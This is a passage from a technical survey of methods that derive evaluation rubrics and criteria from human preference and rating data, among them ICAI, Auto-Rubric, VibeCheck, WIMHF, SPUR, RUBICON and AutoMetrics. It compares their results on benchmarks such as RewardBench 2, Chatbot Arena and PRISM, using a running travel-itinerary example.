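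Findeis and colleagues removed this fallback by marking the rejected answer in every pair as the chosen one and deriving new principles from the flipped labels. Without the principles, GPT-4o matched only 26.9% of these labels, so it could do better only by following the principles. When given them, it matched 66.4% of the labels on pairs that weren't used to derive them. A small reward model (a network that learns to predict people's choices) matched only 38.5% after fine-tuning on the same data. ICAI is also inexpensive, at about $2.20 per run on AlpacaEval.

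However, flipping every label also makes the task simple. A model told only to pick the worse answer would have scored 72.3%, which is more than the principles achieved. The derived rules, such as "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" and "lacks depth in analysis", came close to that instruction. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few rules of this kind give the model an "opposite persona", so that it reverses its choices even on pairs the rules don't cover. The experiment shows that the principles contain information about the choices, but that information may be little more than an instruction to reverse the usual choice.

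The result on synthetic data with arbitrary tastes is harder to explain away. The stated tastes were for cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream, with ten pairs for each. The principles scored 86.7%, while reversing the model's own choices would have scored only 62.2%. But these tastes are much cruder than a real user's, and the principles were tested on the same 30 pairs they were derived from. The labels also may not match the stated tastes. The best run reproduced 29 of the 30 choices with a list that included two rules in favour of blue, which would hardly be possible if the labels favoured green.

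A list of principles that works for one model may fail with another. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same flipped-label principles as GPT-4o and barely improved, apparently because it couldn't follow principles that opposed its own preferences. The Claude models did much better. When Findeis and colleagues gave them the flipped-label list that had performed best in training, Claude 3 Opus rose from 24.2% to 58.9%. GPT-4o reached 70.0% with that list, so the list lost some of its effect when transferred. These results all come from a single list and models from 2024.

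The two experiments on personal and group preferences are weaker. For the two Chatbot Arena users, the gains amount to about one more correct choice out of 12 and half a choice out of 9. One list for user A included the rule "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", which has more to do with the user's question than with the user's preferences. The prompt had asked for specific rules, and the model had few choices to draw them from. Each user's list worked better for that user than for the other, but Findeis and colleagues had picked the two because their preferences differed.

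PRISM contains the choices of 1,396 people from many countries, often in conversations about values or controversial topics. Group A came from a region where people liked the model Mistral-7b more than average. The principles for this group favoured concise answers, and they reproduced 77.2% of its choices but only 37.9% of group B's. This difference may not be cultural, because the data for group A consisted only of pairs in which its members had chosen Mistral-7b over another model. If Mistral-7b's answers tend to be shorter, ICAI would produce principles favouring conciseness from such pairs regardless of who made the choices. A better comparison would use pairs in which people from elsewhere also chose Mistral-7b.

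### Checking each explanation at once

ICAI collects explanations first and tests them later. Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), checks each explanation as soon as the model has written it. Auto-Rubric is unrelated to the Autorubric framework.

A model (Qwen3-32B) reads a pair of answers with the choice marked and writes a small rubric to explain the choice. It then judges the same pair with this rubric. If it picks the rejected answer, it revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. On human choices from HelpSteer3, the first drafts reproduced 86.1% of the choices and the final versions 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, where the choices come from GPT-4's scores, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. This is an easy test, since each rubric only has to favour the chosen answer in the pair it was written for.

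The next step reduces the pile of rules to a small set with little repetition. Auto-Rubric measures the variety of a set by its coding rate:

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²m) )

The columns of the matrix E are the embeddings of the m rules, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in different directions and small when they are nearly the same. For example, if every embedding has length 1, a single rule gives C = ½ log 5, or about 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a rule whose embedding is orthogonal to the first raises it to ½ log 9, or about 1.10.

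The program repeatedly adds the rule that raises C the most and stops when the gain becomes negligible. It processes ten pairs at a time, merging the new rules with those it has already kept. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs, with about 60 rules. A model then arranges these under five headings, such as "Factual Accuracy & Context Consistency", each with a few specific checks.

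The coding rate depends only on the rules' embeddings, so it doesn't take into account whether a rule gives the right verdict on any pair except the one it came from. Xie and colleagues criticise ICAI for often lacking verification, but ICAI tests every candidate on the whole training set, which is a more demanding check than Auto-Rubric's. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, removing Auto-Rubric's check but keeping the revisions lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, and by 2.3 points on another benchmark, RM-Bench. Choosing rules at random instead of by coding rate lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 points on RM-Bench.

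Xie and colleagues emphasise a result on RewardBench 2, which covers factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics, safety and other areas. With the rubric from 70 pairs, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91%. A reward model that Skywork built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a rubric | 74.37% |
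| Qwen3-8B with the hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B with ICAI | 79.73% |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric, from GPT-4's choices | 80.54% |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric, from human choices | 80.91% |
| Skywork reward model, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.20% |
| Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.50% |

The result shows that a general model with a good rubric can match a specialised reward model of the same size. Five runs with different samples of pairs averaged 80.81%, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so luck in the choice of pairs doesn't explain it. But the result doesn't show that 70 pairs can replace 26 million. Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good answers, and it scored 74.37% without a rubric. The judge also reasoned about each item and took the majority of ten votes, while a reward model scores an answer in a single pass. The other Skywork model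 scored well above every version of Qwen3-8B.

The hand-written prompt matters most to a team deciding whether to derive criteria from choices. It required no preference pairs, yet it also beat the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B and achieved about 70% of Auto-Rubric's improvement. ICAI came within 1.2 points of Auto-Rubric with this judge and outscored it with three larger Qwen judges, by 87.45% to 86.46% with the largest. These figures support using explicit criteria much more strongly than they support any one method of deriving them.

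Rubrics derived from human choices also scored almost the same as those derived from GPT-4's choices. Xie and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the rubrics mostly remind the judge of general standards, such as verifying names and dates, that any competent model could list. RewardBench 2 scores can't show which explanation is right because the benchmark doesn't measure the taste of the people who made the original choices. Deriving rubrics from flipped labels, or from the choices of a group with unusual preferences, would have been a better test.

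### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know why users prefer one model to another. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for qualities in which two models' answers differ, then tests whether these qualities predict users' choices. It calls such a quality a vibe and describes it as a scale, for example from formal to friendly.

GPT-4o reads a small sample of paired answers and proposes scales. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. They judge each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The program drops a scale if the two judges hardly agree (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or if the scale barely separates the models that wrote the answers. Logistic regression then uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer the user chose. In later rounds, GPT-4o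 looks for new scales in pairs where the regression wrongly predicted which model wrote an answer.

Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to Chatbot Arena comparisons of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 839 pairs to derive the scales and 839 to test them. The scales identified which model had written each answer with 80% accuracy, but predicted users' choices with only 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ten scales that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any answers predicted the choices equally well. This is unsurprising, because VibeCheck selects scales for telling the models apart and assumes that they matter to users.

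Users tended to choose the more humorous and emotional answers in writing tasks but tended to reject them in science and programming. A criterion like "uses humour" therefore needs a condition for when it applies.

In another test, Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with differences that 200 people had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of them, including ChatGPT's formal tone and longer answers, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. They attribute this omission to a weakness of GPT-4o, which proposed the scales.

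### A common set of preferences

If most people choose for the same few reasons, a team could start from a standard list of criteria and derive only those specific to its own users. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for such a list in 18,319 Chatbot Arena choices. They gave GPT-4o each conversation and the user's choice, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels, then merged them into 230 categories, of which 21 occurred in at least 1% of the conversations. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

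More than 89% of GPT-4o's 4,469 labels fall into the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that the categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the figure describes only the vocabulary of one model answering one prompt. The word "stylistic" in that prompt may also have steered the model away from reasons to do with content. The list would be hard to use as a rubric because it includes both thoroughness and conciseness, which often conflict, and has no rule for which should take priority in a given case.

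To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people some of the conversations and the users' choices, and asked why the users had chosen as they did. The six options included GPT-4o's reason for that conversation, its reasons for other conversations, and "other". The participants selected GPT-4o's reason for that conversation more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. But they were guessing why strangers had made their choices, and a reason written for one conversation will usually fit it better than a reason written for another, even if it played no part in the user's choice. The result shows that people find GPT-4o's explanations plausible, but only the original users could have confirmed that they were true.

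### Reasons that nobody had

ICAI's prompts require a fixed number of rules for every pair, so the model can't answer that a choice looks accidental or that the reason is unclear. One prompt wrongly describes the annotator as looking for bad answers, and the model produces explanations that fit this description. In the clearest example, the AlpacaEval labels were flipped to the opposite of the annotators' preferences, but the model still explained them with rules such as "uses simpler, less engaging language". The resulting lists of rules reproduced two thirds of the flipped labels on new pairs.

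Testing on other pairs removes explanations that fit only one choice, but it can't separate the reason for a choice from the qualities that tend to accompany it. With the original AlpacaEval labels, three of the six lists contained rules favouring wordy or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule, and they warn that several different lists may explain the same choices equally well. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) later built on ICAI with the toolkit *Feedback Forensics* and found that Chatbot Arena users tended to choose answers that were longer, more structured and more factually correct. They call a trait "encouraged" when it correlates with people's choices, and note that this doesn't establish what the people intended.

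A traveller might choose one of two itineraries because it leaves out a museum she has already visited. The model has no information about that visit, but the chosen itinerary is also longer and has clearer headings, so the model proposes these as her reasons. If other travellers also tend to choose longer itineraries, perhaps because those include prices, a rule favouring length will pass ICAI's test. The team would then have a criterion that rewards padding, although no user had asked for longer itineraries.

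## Finding statistical features that predict which answer people choose

The travel team's rule about length began as a model's guess about a single pair of itineraries. A team with thousands of pairs can instead find how paired answers regularly differ, then calculate which differences predict people's choices when length is held constant. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called WIMHF, which uses a language model only to name the features after they are found.

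### Turning a pair of answers into a few numbers

A program first converts each answer into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, none of which has a readable meaning by itself. WIMHF then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. If both answers are itineraries for a week in Lisbon, the subtraction cancels most of what they share and leaves numbers that mainly reflect how they differ.

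To make the result readable, WIMHF trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces the 1,536 numbers to values for 32 features. The decoder stores a pattern of 1,536 numbers for each feature, and it approximates the original list by multiplying each pattern by its feature's value and adding the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt list as close to the original as possible.

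The autoencoder is sparse, meaning that most of the values have to be zero. On average, only about four of the 32 features are active for any one pair. Answers can differ in many ways, but any two usually differ in only a few of them, so this limit pushes the network towards features that a person could recognise. A value's sign shows which answer has more of the feature. If a feature represented prices, +1.3 would mean that answer A has more about prices, −1.3 that answer B does, and 0 that prices don't distinguish them.

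Thirty-two features are few for a sparse autoencoder, but using more added detail without improving predictions. On one large dataset, 72 of 128 features were distinct, compared with 24 of 32. A team that wants very specific criteria might accept the extra duplicates.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

GPT-5 receives five pairs of answers in which a feature has an especially high value and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs, which gives five candidate names for the feature. For each name, GPT-5 mini then picks the answer that fits it better in each of 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these choices and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the name with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if even that name's correlation could easily be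 due to chance.

The autoencoder makes the differences easier to name. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of its 32 features passed. Only 12.7 passed when Movva and colleagues skipped the autoencoder and named the 32 embedding numbers that varied most, and 4.9 passed when they used principal components, a standard way of summarising data.

However, the test is lenient, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical name accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in its feature. Three machine learning researchers read 47 of the names and found all of them clear, though a name can be clear without describing its feature well.

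### From a coefficient to a win rate

The last step brings in people's choices. For each feature, WIMHF fits a logistic regression:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The coefficient γ accounts for the effect of length, so β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length.

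A coefficient is hard to read by itself, so Movva and colleagues also fit a simpler version in which z is 1 if answer A has the feature and 0 if answer B has it. They leave out pairs in which the feature is inactive, then report how far A's predicted win rate changes between the two cases. For refusals on Chatbot Arena, the change is −31 points. With two answers of equal length, coefficients of about α = 0.64 and β = −1.28 would produce this figure:

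- If B refuses, A wins with probability σ(0.64), or 65.5%.
- If A refuses, A wins with probability σ(0.64 − 1.28), or 34.5%.

The 31 points are therefore the difference between an answer's chance of being chosen when it is a refusal and its chance when the competing answer is one. Compared with an even chance, refusing lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by about 15.5 points.

Holding length constant keeps a feature from looking popular just because longer answers have more of it. But other qualities can also occur together. If answers that list prices also tend to have clear headings, for example, the travel team may still not know which of the two people prefer. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause the choices they predict.

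### Values on which the answers never differ

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer people choose. Only finding expressed preferences requires people's choices, so a team can run the first two steps on its generated answers and see which preferences the data could be used to measure before it pays anyone to compare the answers.

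In the regression formula, if a feature is zero in every pair, then β·z is zero for any β. The choices are then equally consistent with people strongly liking the feature, strongly disliking it or being indifferent to it. No method that uses choices alone can recover that preference, however many people take part.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, nobody can choose a religious one.

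Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's answers to a prompt often all leave out values that many people prefer. They had 21 models answer everyday prompts and checked the answers for two pairs of opposing values from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular and rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival. When they asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, substantial numbers preferred answers that leaned towards traditional values or survival.

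How a dataset's answers were generated affects what a team can learn from it. Participants in PRISM and in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers were sampled independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment mostly used sets of answers that one model wrote together to be diverse. The features WIMHF found in PRISM mostly describe whether and how an answer engages with the question, such as whether it discusses abortion or declines to. Those it found in Community Alignment more often describe content, such as traditional choices, luxury or sustainability. PRISM can therefore show that people dislike evasive answers, but it offers little evidence on whether they would like traditional advice.

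Inconsistent choices by PRISM's participants don't explain this limit. Zhang and colleagues replaced the participants' choices with those of an LLM judge that always favoured one value, then fine-tuned models on the result. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat their untuned versions on that value barely more often than chance. With deliberately varied answers to the same prompts, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. However, varying the answers can also introduce a value where it doesn't belong, as with the sustainability advice in Community Alignment.

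If every answer from the travel assistant fills every afternoon, pairwise choices can't show that its users want free time. Users could ask for it in a written comment, even though neither answer offers it.

### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each model predicted people's choices. The AUC is the probability that a model gives A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. The table compares WIMHF's features with the full embeddings they came from and with a fine-tuned Llama reward model with 3 billion parameters, which reads the text itself. The Reddit data consist of replies and the votes they received, and HH-RLHF contains choices that annotators made to help train a helpful and harmless assistant.

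| Dataset | WIMHF features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

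On average, the features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance, although only about four of them are active per pair. Results vary widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a short list of features does nearly as well as the reward model, but on HH-RLHF it misses most of what the reward model learned. One reason may be that WIMHF embeds only the answers, not the prompt. Adding information about how prompt and answer interact made little difference on average, but it raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

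Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. WIMHF is therefore unlikely to produce a criterion like "gets the opening hours right", even if that is what users care about most.

These AUCs also come from the features' numerical values, while a rubric would contain only their names. The names have an average fidelity of 0.33, so an LLM judge applying them to new answers would often reach verdicts that differ from those values. A rubric of WIMHF names would therefore probably predict choices less well than the numerical values do.

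Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with ICAI, which asks a language model to explain individual choices. They took the ten strongest features from each method on five datasets and counted how many predicted choices with statistical significance. WIMHF had 43 out of 50 and ICAI had 28. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. This comparison is also complicated, because ICAI's features entered the regression as an LLM's verdicts, whereas WIMHF's were numbers from the autoencoder, which carry more detail. ICAI also did better on one of the five datasets, which covers safety.

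The difference in the kinds of features the methods found is more informative than the difference in the counts. ICAI found broad principles, such as answering directly and with specifics. It missed users' preferences for formatted answers and for unsafe ones, two strong patterns on Chatbot Arena that a developer would want to know about. Both methods contributed significant features to the joint regression, so a team with enough data could reasonably use both.

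### The same quality can help or hurt

WIMHF finds, unsurprisingly, that people prefer direct answers that stay on topic, and that in most of the datasets they like lists and headings. Most of the other preferences are specific to one dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
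| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The refusals on Chatbot Arena were often justified. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer declined a toxic request and the other complied, usually with sexual or otherwise harmful content. Users overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. A developer therefore has to decide which user preferences belong in a rubric.

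Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in the table aren't directly comparable across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore listed twelve general qualities, had GPT-5 mini judge 10,000 pairs from each dataset on all of them, and ran the same regression on its judgments. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone also helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but it was the quality PRISM's participants disliked most. Reddit users liked a critical stance, which counted against an answer in Community Alignment.

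The data can't separate the effect of who gave the feedback, Reddit users or paid annotators, from the effect of the setting, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. People wrote the Reddit replies, and a joke from a stranger on a forum differs from a chatbot's joke in answer to a serious question. This hardly matters for an evaluation team, because its criteria have to work for its own users in its own product. Another team's rubric is at best a list of candidate criteria to test, and pooling feedback from several sources can cancel out preferences that are strong in each.

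The same thing can happen within one dataset. Suppose business travellers like terse itineraries and families dislike them. With equal numbers of both, the coefficient for terseness could be close to zero, and the team would drop a criterion that matters to both groups. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) addresses this problem for a closely related method that also uses sparse autoencoders. It adds a term to the regression that multiplies each feature by the group, so a feature can have a different effect in each group. On synthetic data in which a difference between two sets of texts reversed after 2011, this was the only method tested that recovered the difference.

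These extra terms become unreliable when a group is small. For small groups in which the effect doesn't reverse, Xu and colleagues instead compare texts only within each group and give every group equal weight. In their test with the rarest target group, this raised the F1 score, a measure of how accurately the method recovered the planted differences, from 0.23 to 0.53. Both methods require the team to know which groups to separate.

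### Features that help a model reconstruct the text

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, also look for features without using people's choices, but they begin with features described in words. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features. The program then removes near-duplicates by clustering, as ICAI does, and GPT-4o marks which of the remaining features each text has.

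A smaller model then receives the list of features that are true of a text, and the program uses perplexity to measure how well the model predicts the text word by word. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the text's words. The program repeatedly adds the feature that lowers the average perplexity most, until it has 50 features or no addition lowers the average. If "written as a day-by-day plan" makes many itineraries easier to predict, the program keeps that feature.

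Bravansky and colleagues derived 50 features from 1,000 preferred answers in each of two datasets. GPT-4 rated answers on each feature from 1 to 10, and they trained a simple model to predict people's choices from the ratings. They compared the results with those from 14 features written by experts.

| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
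| Top 5 derived | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Top 14 derived | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Top 50 derived | 68.1% | 67.9% |

With equal numbers of features, the derived features only match the experts' on Reddit and do worse on HH-RLHF. This is respectable for an automatic method, but the rule for selecting features is poorly suited to preferences. For example, "is about Lisbon" makes an itinerary much easier to predict, but both answers to a request about Lisbon will have that feature, so it can't explain why a user chose one over the other. WIMHF avoids this problem by first subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's. But Bravansky and colleagues measure how accurately a model can predict choices from the named features themselves, which is closer to how a team would use a rubric.

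### Naming the dimensions first

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) reverse WIMHF's order by naming the dimensions before looking for matching patterns in the embeddings. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and describes the low and high ends of each, such as "public" and "private" for actions in a moral dilemma. It then compares options on every dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best fits the resulting scores.

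The named directions greatly reduce what a model has to learn about a person:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(θ · Vᵀδ)

The difference between the two embeddings, δ, has 4,096 numbers. Multiplying it by Vᵀ, which holds the named directions, leaves one number per direction. With ten directions, a person's choices only have to determine the ten weights in θ.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. The named directions predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named directions also did at least as well as the ten that capture the most variation in the embeddings, so using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

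Some participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw three of its inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could adjust it on a five-level scale. Removing inferences raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). Adjusting them added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. In all four cases, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections, even where it predicted their choices no better. Users' approval of a list of derived criteria is therefore not proof that the list is accurate.

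No one has tested the method this way on the outputs of language models. Wojtowicz and colleagues did derive 15 dimensions for these outputs, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, but the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. Much of the uncaptured variation is probably subject matter, which a rubric doesn't have to cover. The dimensions also overlapped more than in the other domains, and a model could have listed most of them without seeing any data.

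### When to use statistics instead of prompting

WIMHF suits a team that has a large dataset and suspects that its users care about something nobody has thought of. Prompted models tend to generate reasons that sound sensible, and few would include that people are voting for toxic content. The autoencoder can detect such a pattern because it picks up any difference that recurs often enough.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. With n pairs in which a feature is active, the standard error of the change in win rate is about 1/√n. If the feature needs an effect of about three standard errors to pass a test that corrects for the number of features, an effect of 10 points requires roughly 900 active pairs. If the feature is active in a tenth of all pairs, the team needs about 9,000 pairs in total. The refusals on Chatbot Arena had a much larger effect and would have shown up in about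 600. Testing a feature's name on 300 active held-out pairs takes another 3,000 pairs at the same rate of activity. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 27,172 messages with their sets of answers, which is ample. The travel team's 65 pairs are far too few for this method, but enough for ICAI.

The other drawback is that feature names can be vague. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raised the win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowered it by 10. The two features must measure different things, but nobody could tell from the names which one to reward. Movva and colleagues advise treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of values for the feature. A team can then rewrite the name as a criterion, have an LLM judge apply it to new pairs, and repeat the regression with the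 judge's verdicts. If the effect disappears, the wording doesn't capture what people were responding to.

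## Selecting and weighting criteria from ratings and behaviour

The travel team has eighty itineraries with one rating each, far too few for a sparse autoencoder. It also has only one itinerary per request, so a model can't compare a chosen answer with a rejected one. The ratings come without reasons, so the team has to get candidate criteria from another source, usually a language model, and then test whether outputs that score well on a criterion also tend to get high ratings. Behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a line of code, can replace the rating.

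### Satisfaction rubrics from chat logs

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) presents SPUR, an early method of this kind developed for Microsoft's assistant Bing Copilot. Bing Copilot's users can click a thumbs up or down. GPT-4 reads each conversation with its rating and lists up to three reasons why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. It then condenses the reasons from all the conversations into ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction. The reasons don't fit into one prompt, so GPT-4 works through them in batches and updates the criteria after each batch.

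To score a new conversation, GPT-4 checks whether each criterion applies and, if it does, estimates from 1 to 10 how much it affects the user's overall satisfaction. The final score is the sum of the estimates for the satisfaction criteria minus the sum for the dissatisfaction criteria. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore influence which criteria GPT-4 proposes, but GPT-4 sets the weights itself, separately for each conversation.

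Using 400 labelled conversations from Bing Copilot, SPUR predicted the thumbs ratings on other conversations with an F1 score of 75.4 (F1 combines precision and recall). GPT-4 scored 68.3 without a rubric. A linear regression on embeddings scored 73.3, so on these data the main benefit of the rubric is that people can read it. The rubric's advantage over the regression was much larger on three sets of task-oriented dialogues with only about 60 to 80 labelled conversations each. In one set, where users book hotels and trains, SPUR scored 59.0 and the regression 29.1.

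The criteria also had to fit the product. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Bing Copilot rubric with one learned from each of the three smaller datasets, F1 rose by between 9% and 21%. Users of the booking assistant were often unhappy because they had to settle for an option they liked less, while inaccurate information was a bigger problem on Bing Copilot.

Several of SPUR's criteria, such as gratitude and negative feedback for Bing Copilot, describe the user's reaction. "The user thanks the assistant" is an excellent predictor of a thumbs up, but it can't help a team that wants to check an itinerary before a traveller sees it. SPUR was built to estimate satisfaction in finished conversations, and it does this well. A team that wants criteria for outputs should tell the model to ignore what the user wrote after the output, or remove those messages first.

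Later work has changed how SPUR combines scores. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) uses SPUR as a baseline and treats scores near zero as neutral, because SPUR distinguishes only satisfied from dissatisfied users. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has the judge list the criteria that apply and then decide the overall verdict itself instead of summing scores.

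### Choosing from a larger pool

SPUR never checks whether another set of criteria would better predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) adds this step for an assistant that helps programmers debug C# code. As in SPUR, GPT-4 extracts reasons from labelled conversations, but each batch adds new criteria to a pool. The program removes duplicates, then builds the rubric one criterion at a time, each time adding the candidate that best separates the scores of good and bad conversations. It measures separation by both the average gap between the scores and how cleanly a single cut-off divides them. It stops at ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction.

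In RUBICON, the judge also rates its agreement with each criterion from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whereas in SPUR it gives a number. RUBICON's prompts describe the debugging task and what a good conversation about it looks like.

Biyani and colleagues collected 100 real conversations and used half to derive the rubric and half to test it. They measured accuracy and the share of conversations that a rubric could classify with at least 90% precision when they left out those with scores too close to the cut-off.

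| Criteria | How the judge scored them | Accuracy | Share classified at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | Number | 58% | 28% |
| SPUR | Agreement scale | 70% | 48% |
| SPUR | Agreement scale, with debugging instructions | 80% | 58% |
| RUBICON | Agreement scale, with debugging instructions | 76% | 84% |

The headline comparison, 28% against 84%, is between the first and last rows, which differ in both the criteria and the scoring. With the same scoring, SPUR's criteria were more accurate than RUBICON's by only two conversations out of 50, and RUBICON's still gave clearer scores. A team with a disappointing rubric should therefore try changing the judge's instructions before it replaces the criteria. Another sign is that a Bing Copilot rubric in which an engineer had replaced seven of the twenty criteria by hand also reached 76%.

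Two of the authors labelled the conversations by reading them and deciding whether the assistant had helped, rather than using users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They agreed on 17 of the 20 conversations that both labelled independently, which is good but falls short of the "almost perfect" agreement they describe. If good and bad conversations were equally common, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.7. The criteria therefore predict the judgments of two experienced developers, which may differ from those of the programmers who asked for help.

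### How AutoMetrics builds a score

In SPUR and RUBICON, the people's labels don't set the weight of each criterion. AutoMetrics, which Ryan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the ratings for this as well. It works in four steps:

1. **Generate.** A model sees outputs with high and low ratings and proposes ways in which they differ. Ten of these become criteria with a short description, and five more get a description of each level from 1 to 5. AutoMetrics also makes two general judge prompts, one containing rated examples and one that a program has optimised on the ratings.
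2. **Retrieve.** AutoMetrics adds a bank of 48 existing metrics, including word-overlap measures, readability formulas and reward models. Of these, 29 need a reference answer, which a travel team won't have. A search program and a language model read a description of every candidate and keep the 30 that seem most relevant.
3. **Regress.** The program scores the rated outputs with all 30 candidates, calculates a weight for each, and keeps the five with the largest weights. It then recalculates the weights for those five and drops any generated criterion with a negative weight.
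4. **Report.** The developer receives the criteria, their weights and the judge's reasoning.

The rule about negative weights applies only to generated criteria because the model wrote them to describe good outputs. An existing metric can reasonably have a negative weight. For example, length can count against an output when people are rating conciseness.

One run on 1-to-5 ratings of travel plans produced this rubric:

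| Candidate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cultural and local integration, with five described levels | 0.196 |
| Cultural and local experiences | 0.193 |
| Range of accommodation | 0.182 |
| Judge prompt with nine rated examples | 0.167 |
| Feasibility and realism | 0.162 |

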